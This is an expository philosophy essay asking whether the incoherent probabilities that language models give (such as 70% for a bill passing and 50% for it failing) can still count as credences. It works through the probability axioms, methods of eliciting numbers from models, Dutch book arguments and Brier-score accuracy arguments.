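# Whether probabilistic incoherence disqualifies language model outputs as credences

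## Credences, coherence and the numbers taken from language models

A credence, or degree of belief, measures how confident someone is that a proposition is true, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who is fairly sure that the last bus has gone might have a credence of 0.8 that it has. Philosophers, statisticians and economists use credences to describe how people weigh evidence and choose under uncertainty, and Bayesians in all three fields hold that a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability.

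Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce numbers that look like credences. Suppose someone asks a model how likely a bill is to become law this year, and it answers 70%. Asked in a fresh conversation how likely the bill is not to become law this year, it answers 50%. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. One might interpret the answers as incoherent credences, or conclude that the model was never expressing degrees of belief and was only writing the sort of number that people write in such places.

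### Degrees of belief and beliefs about probability

The number in a credence measures how strongly someone believes something and is not part of what they believe. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, explain that believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France means believing it very strongly, which is different from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses Amy, who is 50% confident that the courier delivered her package. Amy knows that the objective chance of a past delivery is now either 0 or 1, so her 50% confidence cannot be a belief about that chance. Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, adds that children seem able to be more or less sure of things before they have any concept of probability.

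Not everyone accepts the separation. Lennertz himself argues that a credence is a thought about *evidential* probability, the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, though he concedes that few philosophers share this view. The dispute bears on language models because a written "70%" could be a report of confidence in the bill or a claim about a probability. On the second reading, the 70% and the 50% amount to inconsistent beliefs, and nobody doubts that inconsistent beliefs exist. The puzzle is harder on the majority view, on which the numbers measure the strength of the attitude itself.

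### The axioms and three rules that follow from them

Take a finite stock of basic propositions, together with everything one can build from them using "not", "and" and "or", and write c(A) for the credence in A. The probability axioms, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933, then come to this:

1. c(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
2. c(T) = 1 for every logical truth T, such as "it will rain or it will not rain".
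3. If A and B cannot both be true, then c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B).

Tests of language models mostly use three consequences of these axioms, each a few lines away.

Coherent credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1. "A or not-A" is a logical truth, so by axiom 2 its credence is 1. A and not-A exclude each other, so by axiom 3 this credence also equals c(A) + c(not-A).

A conjunction is never more likely than either of its parts. The proof relies on the fact that logically equivalent propositions get equal credence, which Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also derives. (If A and B are equivalent, "A or not-B" is a logical truth whose parts are mutually exclusive, so c(A) + c(not-B) = 1. By the rule for negations, c(not-B) = 1 − c(B), so c(A) = c(B).) Now A is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and not-B)", whose parts are also mutually exclusive, so c(A) = c(A and B)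 + c(A and not-B). Since the last term cannot be negative, c(A and B) ≤ c(A). The same reasoning applies whenever one proposition entails another. If A entails B, then A is equivalent to "A and B", so c(A) = c(A and B) ≤ c(B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls this general form "No Drop", meaning that credence should not fall as one moves from a claim to something it entails.

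The credence that one of several mutually exclusive alternatives is true equals the sum of the credences in each, however many there are. For three alternatives, this follows from applying axiom 3 to "A or B" and C, then to A and B. If the alternatives also cover every possibility, their credences sum to 1.

These rules apply to all the propositions in the stock, but a test covers only some of them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a definition of coherence that works for any finite list of events. Such a list divides the possible outcomes into "atoms", the finest outcomes one can distinguish using those events. The numbers on the list are coherent when one can spread a total weight of 1 over the atoms so that each event's number equals the total weight of the atoms inside it. For the bill, the two atoms are that it becomes law and that it does not. The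 model's answers give them weights of 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Lowering the 50% to 30% or the 70% to 50% would make the pair coherent, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either change.

Incoherence can be harder to spot. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model put the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall between −1 and 0 (in units of its recent standard deviation) at 0.4000, between 0 and 1 at 0.3833, and between −1 and 1 at 0.8167. Any two of these numbers are compatible, but all three together are incoherent because the probabilities for the two narrower ranges add up to only 0.7833.

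Coherence is also different from being right. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Coherence differs from calibration too, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often claims turn out true (about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% should be true). In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) note that a model which is right on 60% of a benchmark's questions could attach 60% to every answer and score as perfectly calibrated there. The model would be incoherent if it gave 60% to each of two incompatible answers to the same question, because the probabilities would total 120%.

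### Getting a number out of a model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how the model is trained to predict the next token over vast amounts of text, while an algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. To produce text, software draws a token from the output distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it might draw "David", and then "Fincher". Developers usually train the model further so that it answers questions helpfully and, ideally, truthfully.

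The last step of a language model's computation forces the next-token probabilities to lie between 0 and 1 and to sum to 1, so they are always coherent as a distribution over tokens. But the probability that a word comes next is not, on its face, the probability that a claim is true. Incoherence can arise when researchers use the model's output to assign numbers to propositions, which they do in several ways.

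The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. Given "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the model may write "75%", which is its stated probability. A rerun may give another figure because the software draws the answer at random from the model's distribution. Researchers can also ask many times who directed Fight Club and count the answers. If 40 out of 100 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the estimate for Fincher is 40%. Or they can read the token probability directly, without drawing any answers, such as the probability of "True" after "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?"

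Finally, researchers can use a probe, a small classifier that learns to read information, such as whether a sentence is true, from the model's internal activity. The resulting probabilities may also be incoherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether internal probabilities for pairs of statements could come from a joint distribution, and cautions that even if every pair passed, this would not establish that a single distribution underlies all the model's beliefs. As the stock example above shows, a set can fail even when every pair in it passes.

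### The assent formula

Of these methods, token probability has the most developed philosophical account behind it. Hofweber and colleagues build theirs in three steps. Start with the question "Is it the case that p?" and take the probability of "yes" as the credence in p. This comes out too low, since the model might also agree with "yeah" or "indeed". So add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and call the total assent. That is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies that dodge the question, such as a remark that an AI model cannot address issues of this kind. So add up the ways of disagreeing as well, call that total dissent, and leave the dodges out:

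credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

In practice, one can count only "yes" as assent and only "no" as dissent, which Hofweber and colleagues call the Yes-No approximation. Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it, partly because replies like "probably" fit neither category.

The running example could arise from figures like these, which are invented. When the model is asked whether the bill will become law, it assigns a probability of 0.42 to assent, 0.18 to dissent and 0.40 to evasions. The credence is 0.42 / 0.60, or 70%. When the model is asked whether the bill will *not* become law, it assigns 0.35 to assent and 0.35 to dissent, so the credence is 50%.

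Within either prompt, the shares of assent and dissent sum to 1 whatever the model does, because they are fractions of the same total. They are 70% and 30% for the positive question, and 50% and 50% for the negative one. A researcher who took the "no" share as the credence in the negation would therefore find perfect coherence every time, and the result would not be evidence that the model is coherent. The same problem affects counts of repeated answers, since the shares of different answers to one question must also sum to 1. Stated probabilities avoid it only if the researcher doesn't adjust them. Some experiments ask for a "yes" and a "no" figure together and then rescale the two to sum to 1.

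A real test of coherence therefore has to compare answers across prompts. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked models to classify short texts. They posed the questions "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" separately and checked whether the two "yes" probabilities summed to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum was off by an average of 0.293 using token probabilities and 0.122 using stated ones. The 70/50 pair, which is off by 0.2, is ordinary by that standard. The difference between the two methods also shows that "the model's probability" for a claim is ambiguous unless one specifies how the number is obtained.

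Researchers must partly choose which prompts to test together for coherence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, put related questions both in separate chats and in a single chat, and treat coherence within one chat as the weaker requirement. In a single chat, a model that has given an event a probability of 70% can see that answer and subtract it from 100 when asked how likely the event is not to happen. Separate chats test whether the same set of probabilities underlies answers the model gives without seeing its other answers. Andrews, in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), would keep the assigned role the same across such chats (a weather forecaster, say), because it is unclear that a model should give the same probabilities when prompts cast it as different characters. That seems right, since an actor who sounds sure of something in one part and doubtful in another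 has not thereby shown incoherent credences.

### The disqualifying argument

The suspicion that the bill numbers express no degrees of belief can take the form of a short argument:

1. The numbers that language models output are incoherent.
2. Credences must be coherent.
3. So the numbers that language models output are not credences.

Strictly, no output is a credence, since an output is a piece of text or a figure in a computation and a credence is a state of whoever has it. Here "is a credence" is short for "expresses a credence". Coherence is a property of sets of numbers. Neither the 70% nor the 50% is incoherent by itself, so the argument has to disqualify a whole set at once, and its defenders need to say how far the set extends, for example whether the incoherence about the bill also counts against the model's answers about Paris.

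Several recent papers come close to arguing that incoherent outputs cannot be credences. Filbry and colleagues call coherence a "necessary prerequisite" for reading a model's outputs as posterior distributions, the probabilities that result from updating on evidence. Matta and colleagues conclude from their tests that current confidence estimates "cannot be interpreted as coherent probabilities". Both statements are close to true by definition, because incoherent numbers do not form a probability distribution. They imply that the outputs are not credences only if credences must form a probability distribution, which is the point at issue. Freedman and Toni, in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025), take violations of coherence to imply that an agent lacks the capacity for robust probabilistic reasoning. That is a criticism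 of how well the agent reasons, and it would also apply to many people who have degrees of belief.

Whether the argument is valid depends on what "must" means in "credences must be coherent". On the constitutive reading, a state has to be coherent, fully or nearly, to count as a credence at all, just as a figure must have three sides to be a triangle. The conclusion then follows if the incoherence is too severe to count as near coherence. On the normative reading, credences ought to be coherent, but incoherent ones are still credences, though faulty, just as a driver who fails to stop at a red light is still a driver. The argument is then invalid, because its premises allow that the 70% and the 50% express two credences, at least one of which the model ought not to have.

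The textbook formulations favour the normative reading. Titelbaum defines probabilism as the position that *rational* credences satisfy the axioms. His textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* separates the descriptive thesis that numbers can usefully represent people's attitudes from the normative thesis about which numbers are rational. Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments* (1996), allows that someone can have a higher degree of belief in P than in "P or Q", and treats this as a failure of ideal rationality. Lennertz describes being 75% confident of a claim and 75% confident of its negation as irrational, not as impossible. Hofweber and colleagues apply the same view to language models. Their formula does not require that assent to not-p match dissent from p, and they say that this match is at best a norm of rationality, which in their view binds only some models. By their definition,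 the model in the example has a credence of 0.7 that the bill will become law and 0.5 that it will not.

Usage does not settle the matter, though. Philosophers may define probabilism as a norm and still think that a state that violates it badly enough is no longer a credence, much as a move that breaks enough of the rules of chess is no longer a chess move. A defender of the disqualifying argument needs a reason to think this, and the definitions give no reason for or against it.

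Even if we accept the constitutive claim, it follows only that the outputs are not credences. The model may still have credences. Andrews and Sarkar note that coherence in their sense is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its "true" beliefs. Matta and colleagues point out that a violation refutes the combination of two hypotheses, that the underlying beliefs are coherent and that the method of measurement reports them faithfully, so one can keep either by giving up the other. For example, the model might have a credence of 0.6 about the bill that both questions distort. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) explores this possibility by looking for more coherent probabilities in a model's internal representations.

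Coherent outputs also don't establish that a system has credences. A printed table of weather odds can be coherent, but the table has no credences. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. For them, the case depends on whether credences would best explain what the models can do. That question would remain open even if a model gave coherent answers of 70% and 30% about the bill.

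## Dutch book arguments and what a guaranteed loss shows

The disqualifying argument needs a reason to think that credences must be coherent, in one sense of "must" or the other. The most famous argument for coherence concerns betting. Frank Ramsey mentioned it almost in passing in "Truth and Probability" (written in 1926), and Bruno de Finetti made it central to his theory of probability in *La prévision* (1937).

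Both men tied degrees of belief to betting prices. According to the philosopher Alan Hájek's survey *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has credence p in a claim if and only if they value a bet that pays S if the claim is true, and nothing otherwise, at p times S. That value is both the most they would pay for the bet and the least they would sell it for. If the bet pays 1, its price equals the credence. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each at the person's own prices, that together lose them money however things turn out.

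Suppose the model that gives a 70% probability to the bill becoming law and 50% to it not becoming law treats these probabilities as prices for bets. An opponent sells it one bet for 0.70 that pays 1 if the bill becomes law, and another for 0.50 that pays 1 if it does not. The model pays 1.20 in total and receives 1 whichever bet wins, so it is certain to lose 0.20.

| Outcome | Net result of the 0.70 bet | Net result of the 0.50 bet | Total |
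|---|---|---|---|
| The bill becomes law | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| It does not | −0.70 | +0.50 | −0.20 |

The opponent needs no knowledge of politics to do this, only the two prices.

### The theorem and its converse

The example generalises to anyone whose prices are a for a bet that pays 1 if A is true and b for a bet that pays 1 if A is false. If a + b is more than 1, an opponent sells them both bets. They pay a + b, get back 1, and lose a + b − 1. If a + b is less than 1, the opponent buys both bets from them. They take in a + b, pay out 1, and lose 1 − (a + b). They avoid a sure loss on these bets only if a + b = 1.

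For additivity, let A and B be claims that cannot both be true, with prices a and b, and let r be the price for "A or B". Suppose r is more than a + b. The opponent sells the person the bet on "A or B" and buys separate bets on A and on B from them. The person starts out down r − (a + b) and never recovers it, because the payouts cancel. If A is true, the person collects 1 on "A or B" and pays out 1 on A. The same happens with B, and if neither is true, no bet pays out. If r is less than a + b, the opponent reverses every bet, and the person loses a + b − r.

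The stock forecasts in the previous section fail in this way. If the model sold bets on the two narrow ranges and bought one on the wide range they make up, it would take in 0.7833, pay 0.8167, and lose 0.0334 wherever the return fell.

Violating either of the other two axioms also guarantees a loss. Someone with a negative price for a bet would pay another person to take it, even though the bet can never cost that person anything. Someone whose price for a logical truth is below 1 would sell a bet that is certain to pay 1 for less than 1, and someone whose price is above 1 would buy that bet for more than it pays. Together these cases prove the *Dutch book theorem*: if a set of betting prices violates the probability axioms, there is a Dutch book against it.

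The theorem alone does not favour coherence, because coherent prices might also be open to a Dutch book. Hájek compares arguing from it alone to warning people that they will eventually die if they break some rule, when those who keep the rule will die too. The argument also needs the *converse theorem*, that there is no Dutch book against a set of prices that obeys the axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955.

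The converse holds because coherent prices all come from some assignment of weights to the possible outcomes, with the weights adding up to 1. A bet on A pays 1 in outcomes whose total weight is the price of A, so its weighted average payout equals its price, and its average net gain is 0 whether it is bought or sold. Any finite collection of these bets therefore also has an average net gain of 0, so it cannot lose money in every outcome.

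The protection covers only finite sets of bets at those prices, and people with coherent credences can still face sure losses across time if they revise those credences badly when new evidence comes in. For a list of forecasts made at one time, though, the two theorems together give an exact test of coherence. Andrews and Sarkar rely on this when they measure a model's incoherence by the profit an opponent could guarantee.

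### From losing bets to faulty credences

The argument so far is mathematics about prices, and hardly anyone disputes it. To extend it to credences, Hájek's reconstruction adds three premises: that people's credences match their betting prices, that anyone whose prices allow a Dutch book is exposed to a sure loss, and that anyone exposed to a sure loss is irrational. Philosophers have disputed all three premises.

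The price someone names for a bet can easily differ from their credence. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may gamble at terrible odds without being confident of winning. Susan Vineberg gives a subtler case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch book arguments. Someone has to name a price for a bet on a sentence that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, with no idea which, against an opponent who knows. A price of 0.5 guarantees a loss, because the opponent will buy the bet if the sentence is true and sell it if the sentence is false, whereas a price of 0 or 1 might be right. So it may be sensible to name an extreme price, even though a credence of 0.5 seems to fit the evidence better.

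The usual reply is to replace money with utility, a measure of how much someone values an outcome. Hájek points out that this may make the bets redundant, because utilities usually come from a representation theorem that already provides an argument for coherence. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules can be described as maximising expected utility with coherent credences.

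The link also assumes a single price for buying and selling a bet, which some people may not have. Someone whose view of the bill is imprecise might buy a bet on it only at 0.50 or less and sell one only at 0.70 or more. For a bet against the bill, the corresponding limits are 0.30 and 0.50. The two selling prices, 0.70 and 0.50, are the numbers in the running example, but no opponent can exploit them because this person would not *buy* at those prices. The 70% and the 50% are therefore consistent if they are read as ceilings. Still, a bare "70%" doesn't look like a ceiling, and a defender of the model would need some evidence that it is one.

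The package objection is that someone can find each of several bets acceptable without being willing to take them all together. Vineberg describes a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might take either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both, since he could lose both and have to walk home. The opponent therefore cannot assume that he would pay the sum of the separate prices for the pair. One bet can also affect the outcome of another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour could make him lose a bet on her mood.

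Hájek thinks defenders can't just set aside cases where bets interfere with each other, because someone's only incoherent credences might concern exactly the claims in those bets, and the argument was supposed to apply to all incoherence. But the objection looks weak for the bill. The stakes can be small, and the pair of bets pays exactly 1 whatever happens, so its value is hardly in doubt. Someone who kept the prices of 0.70 and 0.50 but refused the pair at 1.20 would need some reason why owning one bet makes the other less valuable, and none is apparent.

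Another objection, which Vineberg credits to Hájek, is that incoherent prices also make guaranteed gains possible. If the model *sells* the two bets about the bill instead of buying them, it takes in 1.20, pays out 1 and is 0.20 better off however Parliament votes. By parallel reasoning, one ought to be incoherent so as to be open to sure gains. (Hájek calls this the "Czech Book" argument.)

Hájek's own solution is that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. Someone with coherent credences of 0.70 and 0.30 would buy the two bets for 0.60 and 0.20 and make 0.20 for certain. So coherent people can have sure gains too, but among people who accept only bets they consider fair or better, only the incoherent can have sure losses of this kind. That restores the asymmetry, but it doesn't show that an incoherent person will actually do worse, since someone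 whose opponents always took the losing side would profit from being incoherent.

People with incoherent credences can also decline to bet, and most will never meet anyone who knows their credences and wants to exploit them. Hájek observes that going to Venice exposes one to the possibility of a painful death there, which is hardly a reason to stay away. Even if the losses were certain, they might show only that incoherence has bad practical consequences. In Christensen's example, a Bayesian police force tortures everyone with incoherent credences. It would then be prudent to be coherent, but the torture would not show what is wrong with incoherent credences as credences.

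### The loss as a symptom

These objections are strong if the argument is meant as financial advice, but many of its defenders never meant it that way. Ramsey objected that if someone broke the laws of probability, "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". The sure loss is a consequence of this. Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt have developed this reading, in which the Dutch book only illustrates that a person values the same thing in two ways, a fault Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency".

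In the running example, a bet that pays 1 if the bill fails is worth the same, in every outcome, as having 1 and owing someone a bet that pays 1 if the bill passes. So if the first bet is worth 0.50, the bet on the bill passing must also be worth 0.50, but the model prices it at 0.70. The model therefore gives the same thing two prices depending on how the question is put, and this would be true even if no opponent existed.

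Not all incoherence has this form. Vineberg mentions someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they do not know it has been proved. A logical truth should have credence 1, so this person is incoherent, but they seem only to have missed a fact of logic, and it is hard to find anything to which they give two different values. The diagnosis fits failures of the negation rule, like the one about the bill, much better.

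In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen agrees that the loss is a symptom of an underlying problem, but he finds it implausible that the problem lies in preferences about bets when someone is more confident of P than of "P or Q". He imagines beings who have beliefs about the world but no preferences at all. Any of them who thought P likelier than "P or Q" would surely still be making a mistake.

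Christensen's alternative is that a degree of belief *sanctions* certain bets as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the believer has any inclination to bet. A credence of 2/3, for example, sanctions a bet at odds of 2 to 1. If one can work out from the odds alone how to inflict a sure loss on anyone who accepts them, the odds are defective, and so is any single set of beliefs that sanctions them all. He thinks this argument gives intuitive support, though not conclusive proof, to the view that the probability axioms are for degrees of belief what logical consistency is for beliefs. To deal with bus fares and similar cases, he later restricted the step about sanctioning to "simple agents", who value only money and value each extra dollar equally, and argued that beliefs that are defective in them are defective in everyone.

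Vineberg is not persuaded that this removes preferences from the argument. Beliefs justify bets only together with some view of what is worth having, so the simple agent's defect lies in the combination of beliefs and preferences, and the same beliefs might be harmless alongside other preferences. She allows that the argument shows incoherence to be "an evaluative defect", given idealised assumptions about how credences and valuations connect. That seems the fairest assessment. The argument is good against someone who uses credences to value options in the standard way, but it is less compelling against someone who has credences without using them like this.

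### A criticism of credences that exist

All these versions assume that someone already has degrees of belief, and then find fault with those degrees. Hájek concludes that if your credences violate the probability calculus, you are irrational. Nobody could ever meet that condition if incoherent credences were impossible. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) also describes Ramsey and de Finetti's argument as aiming to establish a norm, that credences *ought* to obey the axioms. So even a wholly successful Dutch book argument would support the claim that credences ought to be coherent, and the argument that incoherence disqualifies outputs as credences would still be invalid.

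A sure loss is not a contradiction, since it is logically possible to pay 1.20 for two bets that will together return 1. The Dutch book argument therefore does not work as a proof by contradiction of the constitutive claim. Deriving a sure loss from the supposition that a person has incoherent credences does not show that nobody can have them.

Defining credences as betting prices, as de Finetti did, undermines the claim that incoherence disqualifies outputs as credences. People can post any prices they like, including 0.70 on a bill passing and 0.50 on it failing. If the prices are the credences, then whoever posts those prices has incoherent credences. The Dutch book theorem itself is about prices that break the probability axioms, and de Finetti needed the word "incoherent" to describe degrees of belief that are open to a Dutch book.

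Ramsey distinguishes two levels of consistency in a passage that Hájek quotes. Having "any definite degree of belief" already requires willingness to bet on a given proposition at the same odds whatever the stake. Obeying the laws of probability requires "a further measure of consistency" between the odds on different propositions. On this account, coherence across propositions is not part of what it is to have a degree of belief. The model with the 70/50 pair could still meet the first requirement. A model whose odds on the bill changed with the size of the stake would fail it, and so would lack a definite degree of belief about the bill, which is a more basic problem than incoherence.

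Ramsey also measured beliefs through preferences that obey certain laws. If someone's preferences break those laws, it is unclear which degrees of belief the method should assign to them. This can give the constitutive claim some support, but the support comes from the method of measurement and not from the guaranteed loss.

Christensen notices a tension in views that build betting preferences into belief. If being confident of P partly consists in wanting a prize that depends on P, then by the same reasoning it should partly consist in being confident of "P or Q", since beliefs have typical links to other beliefs as well as to preferences. But the probability axioms are interesting as a norm only if the link between beliefs can fail. If it can, there is no good reason to insist that the link to preferences cannot, and so credences are not simply betting preferences. A defender of these views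 could reply that neither link can fail, but then nobody could be incoherent in this way, and the Dutch book argument could not be used to criticise anyone.

### Prices without money, from separate conversations

A language model that answers "70%" has usually not offered to buy a bet, and it has no money to lose, so the financial version of the argument does not apply to it. Andrews and Sarkar state that the "profits" they compute against models measure incoherence, not financial returns. A user who bets on the model's numbers can lose real money, which is a good reason to want coherent forecasts. But that risk concerns how useful the numbers are, not whether they are credences, since a user could lose money the same way by betting on a misprinted table of odds.

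On Skyrms and Armendt's reading, Ramsey's version also requires more than numbers, because the fault lies in how someone values options. It applies to a model only if the model's probabilities guide its choices in roughly the standard way. Christensen's version is the easiest to apply to models, because he thinks incoherent believers would be at fault even if they had no preferences. But it applies only if the model has beliefs. None of the versions can establish that a model has beliefs or provide evidence that it doesn't.

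The separate conversations raise a different difficulty, because two people can be open to a Dutch book as a pair even if each is coherent. In Hájek's example, Jack gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3 and Jill gives it 0.4. Anyone can buy a one-dollar bet on rain from Jack for 30 cents, sell one to Jill for 40, and make a certain profit of 10 cents. The theorem applies to any list of prices, whoever set them, so the loss on the 70/50 pair cannot reveal a fault in anyone's credences until someone shows that both prices belong to one believer.

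Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that models questioned in separate instances are bound to be open to Dutch books. He distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which lasts for only one conversation. If the believer is the model, its two answers about the bill make it incoherent. If the believer is the agent of the context, the answers come from two believers who disagree, like Jack and Jill. The answers then no longer support the first premise of the disqualifying argument, because each believer may be perfectly coherent.

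The comparison with Jack and Jill is imperfect. Two people usually disagree because they have seen different evidence or weigh it differently, but the two conversations about the bill run on the same trained model, and neither contains evidence that the other lacks. They differ only in the wording of the question and the randomness in drawing an answer. If the gap persists over many reruns, the wording must be causing it. Ramsey objected to something very close to this, a valuation that depends on the form in which the options are offered.

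## Accuracy arguments and whether they apply to language models

Unlike Dutch book arguments, which rely on bets, accuracy arguments evaluate credences by their distance from the truth. They could therefore apply to the beings Christensen imagined, who have beliefs but no preferences, and perhaps to a language model that has nothing to stake.

### The Brier score

Meteorologists have used the *Brier score* to grade forecasts since Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. It treats 1 as the ideal credence in a true claim and 0 as the ideal credence in a false one, squares the gap between each credence and its ideal, and adds up the squares. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. The model that gives 70% to the bill becoming law and 50% to it not becoming law scores 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if the bill becomes law, and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it doesn't.

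Credences of 60% and 40% would have scored 0.32 or 0.72, depending on what Parliament does. They are closer to the truth than the 70/50 pair in either case, so they *dominate* it. The table adds two other coherent pairs and gives the total error without squaring, which matters below.

| Credences (law / not law) | Brier score if law | Brier score if not | Absolute error if law | Absolute error if not |
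|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 50 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each of the last two rows restores coherence by changing only one of the model's numbers. Neither dominates the original pair, because each does worse than the original in one of the two cases. The coherent pairs that do better in both cases all put the bill's chances between about 58.8% and 60.8%.

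De Finetti proved in 1974 that the example generalises. Under the Brier score, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set, and no coherent set is dominated by any other set. Predd, Osherson and colleagues extended the result to a much wider class of scores in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). In one of their examples, event E cannot happen without event F, so a forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is incoherent. A forecast of 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F gets a lower, and therefore better, Brier score in every possible case. It scores 0.17 against 0.205 if both events happen, 0.37 against 1.105 if only F happens, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither happens.

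### The nearest coherent point

The theorem has a simple geometric explanation. We can plot each pair of credences as a point, with the credence that the bill will become law on the horizontal axis and the credence that it won't on the vertical axis. The ideal credences are at (1, 0) if the bill becomes law and at (0, 1) if it does not. The coherent pairs are the points on the line between these two, since their coordinates add to 1.

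The model's pair, (0.7, 0.5), lies off this line. The nearest point on the line is (0.6, 0.4), and the segment joining the two points is perpendicular to the line. The Brier score is the squared distance from a pair of credences to the corner that represents the truth. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from (0.7, 0.5) to either corner equals the squared distance to (0.6, 0.4), which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, plus the squared distance from (0.6, 0.4) to that corner. Replacing the model's pair with (0.6, 0.4) would therefore lower its Brier score by 0.02 whichever corner represents the truth.

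Each additional claim adds a dimension, and there is one corner for each possible combination of truth and falsehood. The coherent sets of credences are the weighted averages of the corners, and they form a solid shape without dents. Moving from a point outside the shape towards the nearest point in it, even part of the way, brings one closer to every corner. The squared distance to each corner falls by at least the square of the distance moved. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, use distances of this kind to measure incoherence.

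### Why squared error?

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce used these results to argue for probabilism. If more accurate credences are better credences, it seems irrational to hold one set when another is certain to be more accurate. The argument depends on how one measures accuracy as well as on the geometry.

Absolute error adds up the gaps without squaring them. Under this measure, the 70/50 and 60/40 pairs both score 0.8 if the bill becomes law and 1.2 if it does not. No other coherent pair dominates 70/50 either, because it would have to give the bill more than 60% to score below 0.8 in the first case and less than 60% to score below 1.2 in the second.

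In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher uses this weakness against Joyce's 1998 argument, which relied on six axioms about measures of accuracy. Maher finds two of the axioms implausible and shows that the argument fails without them. One of the two requires that averaging two equally inaccurate sets of credences always yields a more accurate set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, Joyce's reasons support only the weaker claim that the average is never less accurate. Absolute error satisfies the weaker claim, since the average of 70/50 and 60/40 is 65/45, and all three score 0.8 and 1.2.

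In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce concedes that he had not justified all his original conditions, but he still rejects absolute error. Suppose someone is about to roll a fair die and has a credence of 1/6 in each face coming up. Their total absolute error will be 10/6. If they had a credence of 0 in each face, their total error would be only 1. So however the die lands, absolute error rates the obviously correct credences below a set of beliefs that cannot all be true, since one face must come up. The Brier score, on which lower is also better, favors the credences of 1/6, which score 0.83 while the credences of 0 score 1.

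The underlying problem is that absolute error is not *strictly proper*. A score is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score better than any others. Someone who is 60% confident of a claim expects a squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and expects any other credence to do worse (65% would give 0.2425). Their expected absolute error is 0.48 at 60%, 0.47 at 65% and 0.40 at 100%. So someone who wanted to minimise absolute error would have reason to be certain of anything they thought more likely than not.

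Joyce, adapting an argument by Allan Gibbard, holds that credences undermine themselves if they imply that other credences would be better. Having such credences resembles saying "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is". A credence of 60% is sometimes clearly right, for example when someone knows that the objective chance is 60% and knows nothing else relevant. A good measure of accuracy should not make that credence self-undermining.

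Joyce also shows that a weaker condition than strict propriety is enough for a dominance theorem about mutually exclusive alternatives that cover every possibility. The score must still be finite and continuous and reward moves towards the truth, but the weaker condition requires only that no rival matches or beats a coherent set of credences in every case. Absolute error fails even this condition, because the incoherent 70/50 pair matches the coherent 60/40 pair in both cases.

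A sceptic may ask why coherent credences deserve this protection and incoherent ones do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mischievous god who tells someone that a particular incoherent set of credences is the uniquely rational response to their evidence. If adopting that set could be rational, the same reasoning would protect it from domination. One can reply that only coherent credences are ever uniquely rational, but that is close to assuming probabilism. So the defence of strictly proper scores is not neutral on whether credences must be coherent. Still, the die example seems a good reason to reject absolute error, even for someone undecided about coherence.

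There are also many strictly proper scores, and the credences that improve on an incoherent pair can differ from one score to another. Moving from 70/50 to 60/40 is an improvement under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which penalises a credence by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. But Joyce describes a strictly proper score that treats true and false claims differently. Under that score, the coherent pairs that dominate 70/50 put the bill's chances between about 61.1% and 63.4%, which does not overlap with the Brier score's range. Some coherent pair is sure to be better than 70/50 under each of these two scores, but no coherent pair is sure to be better under both.

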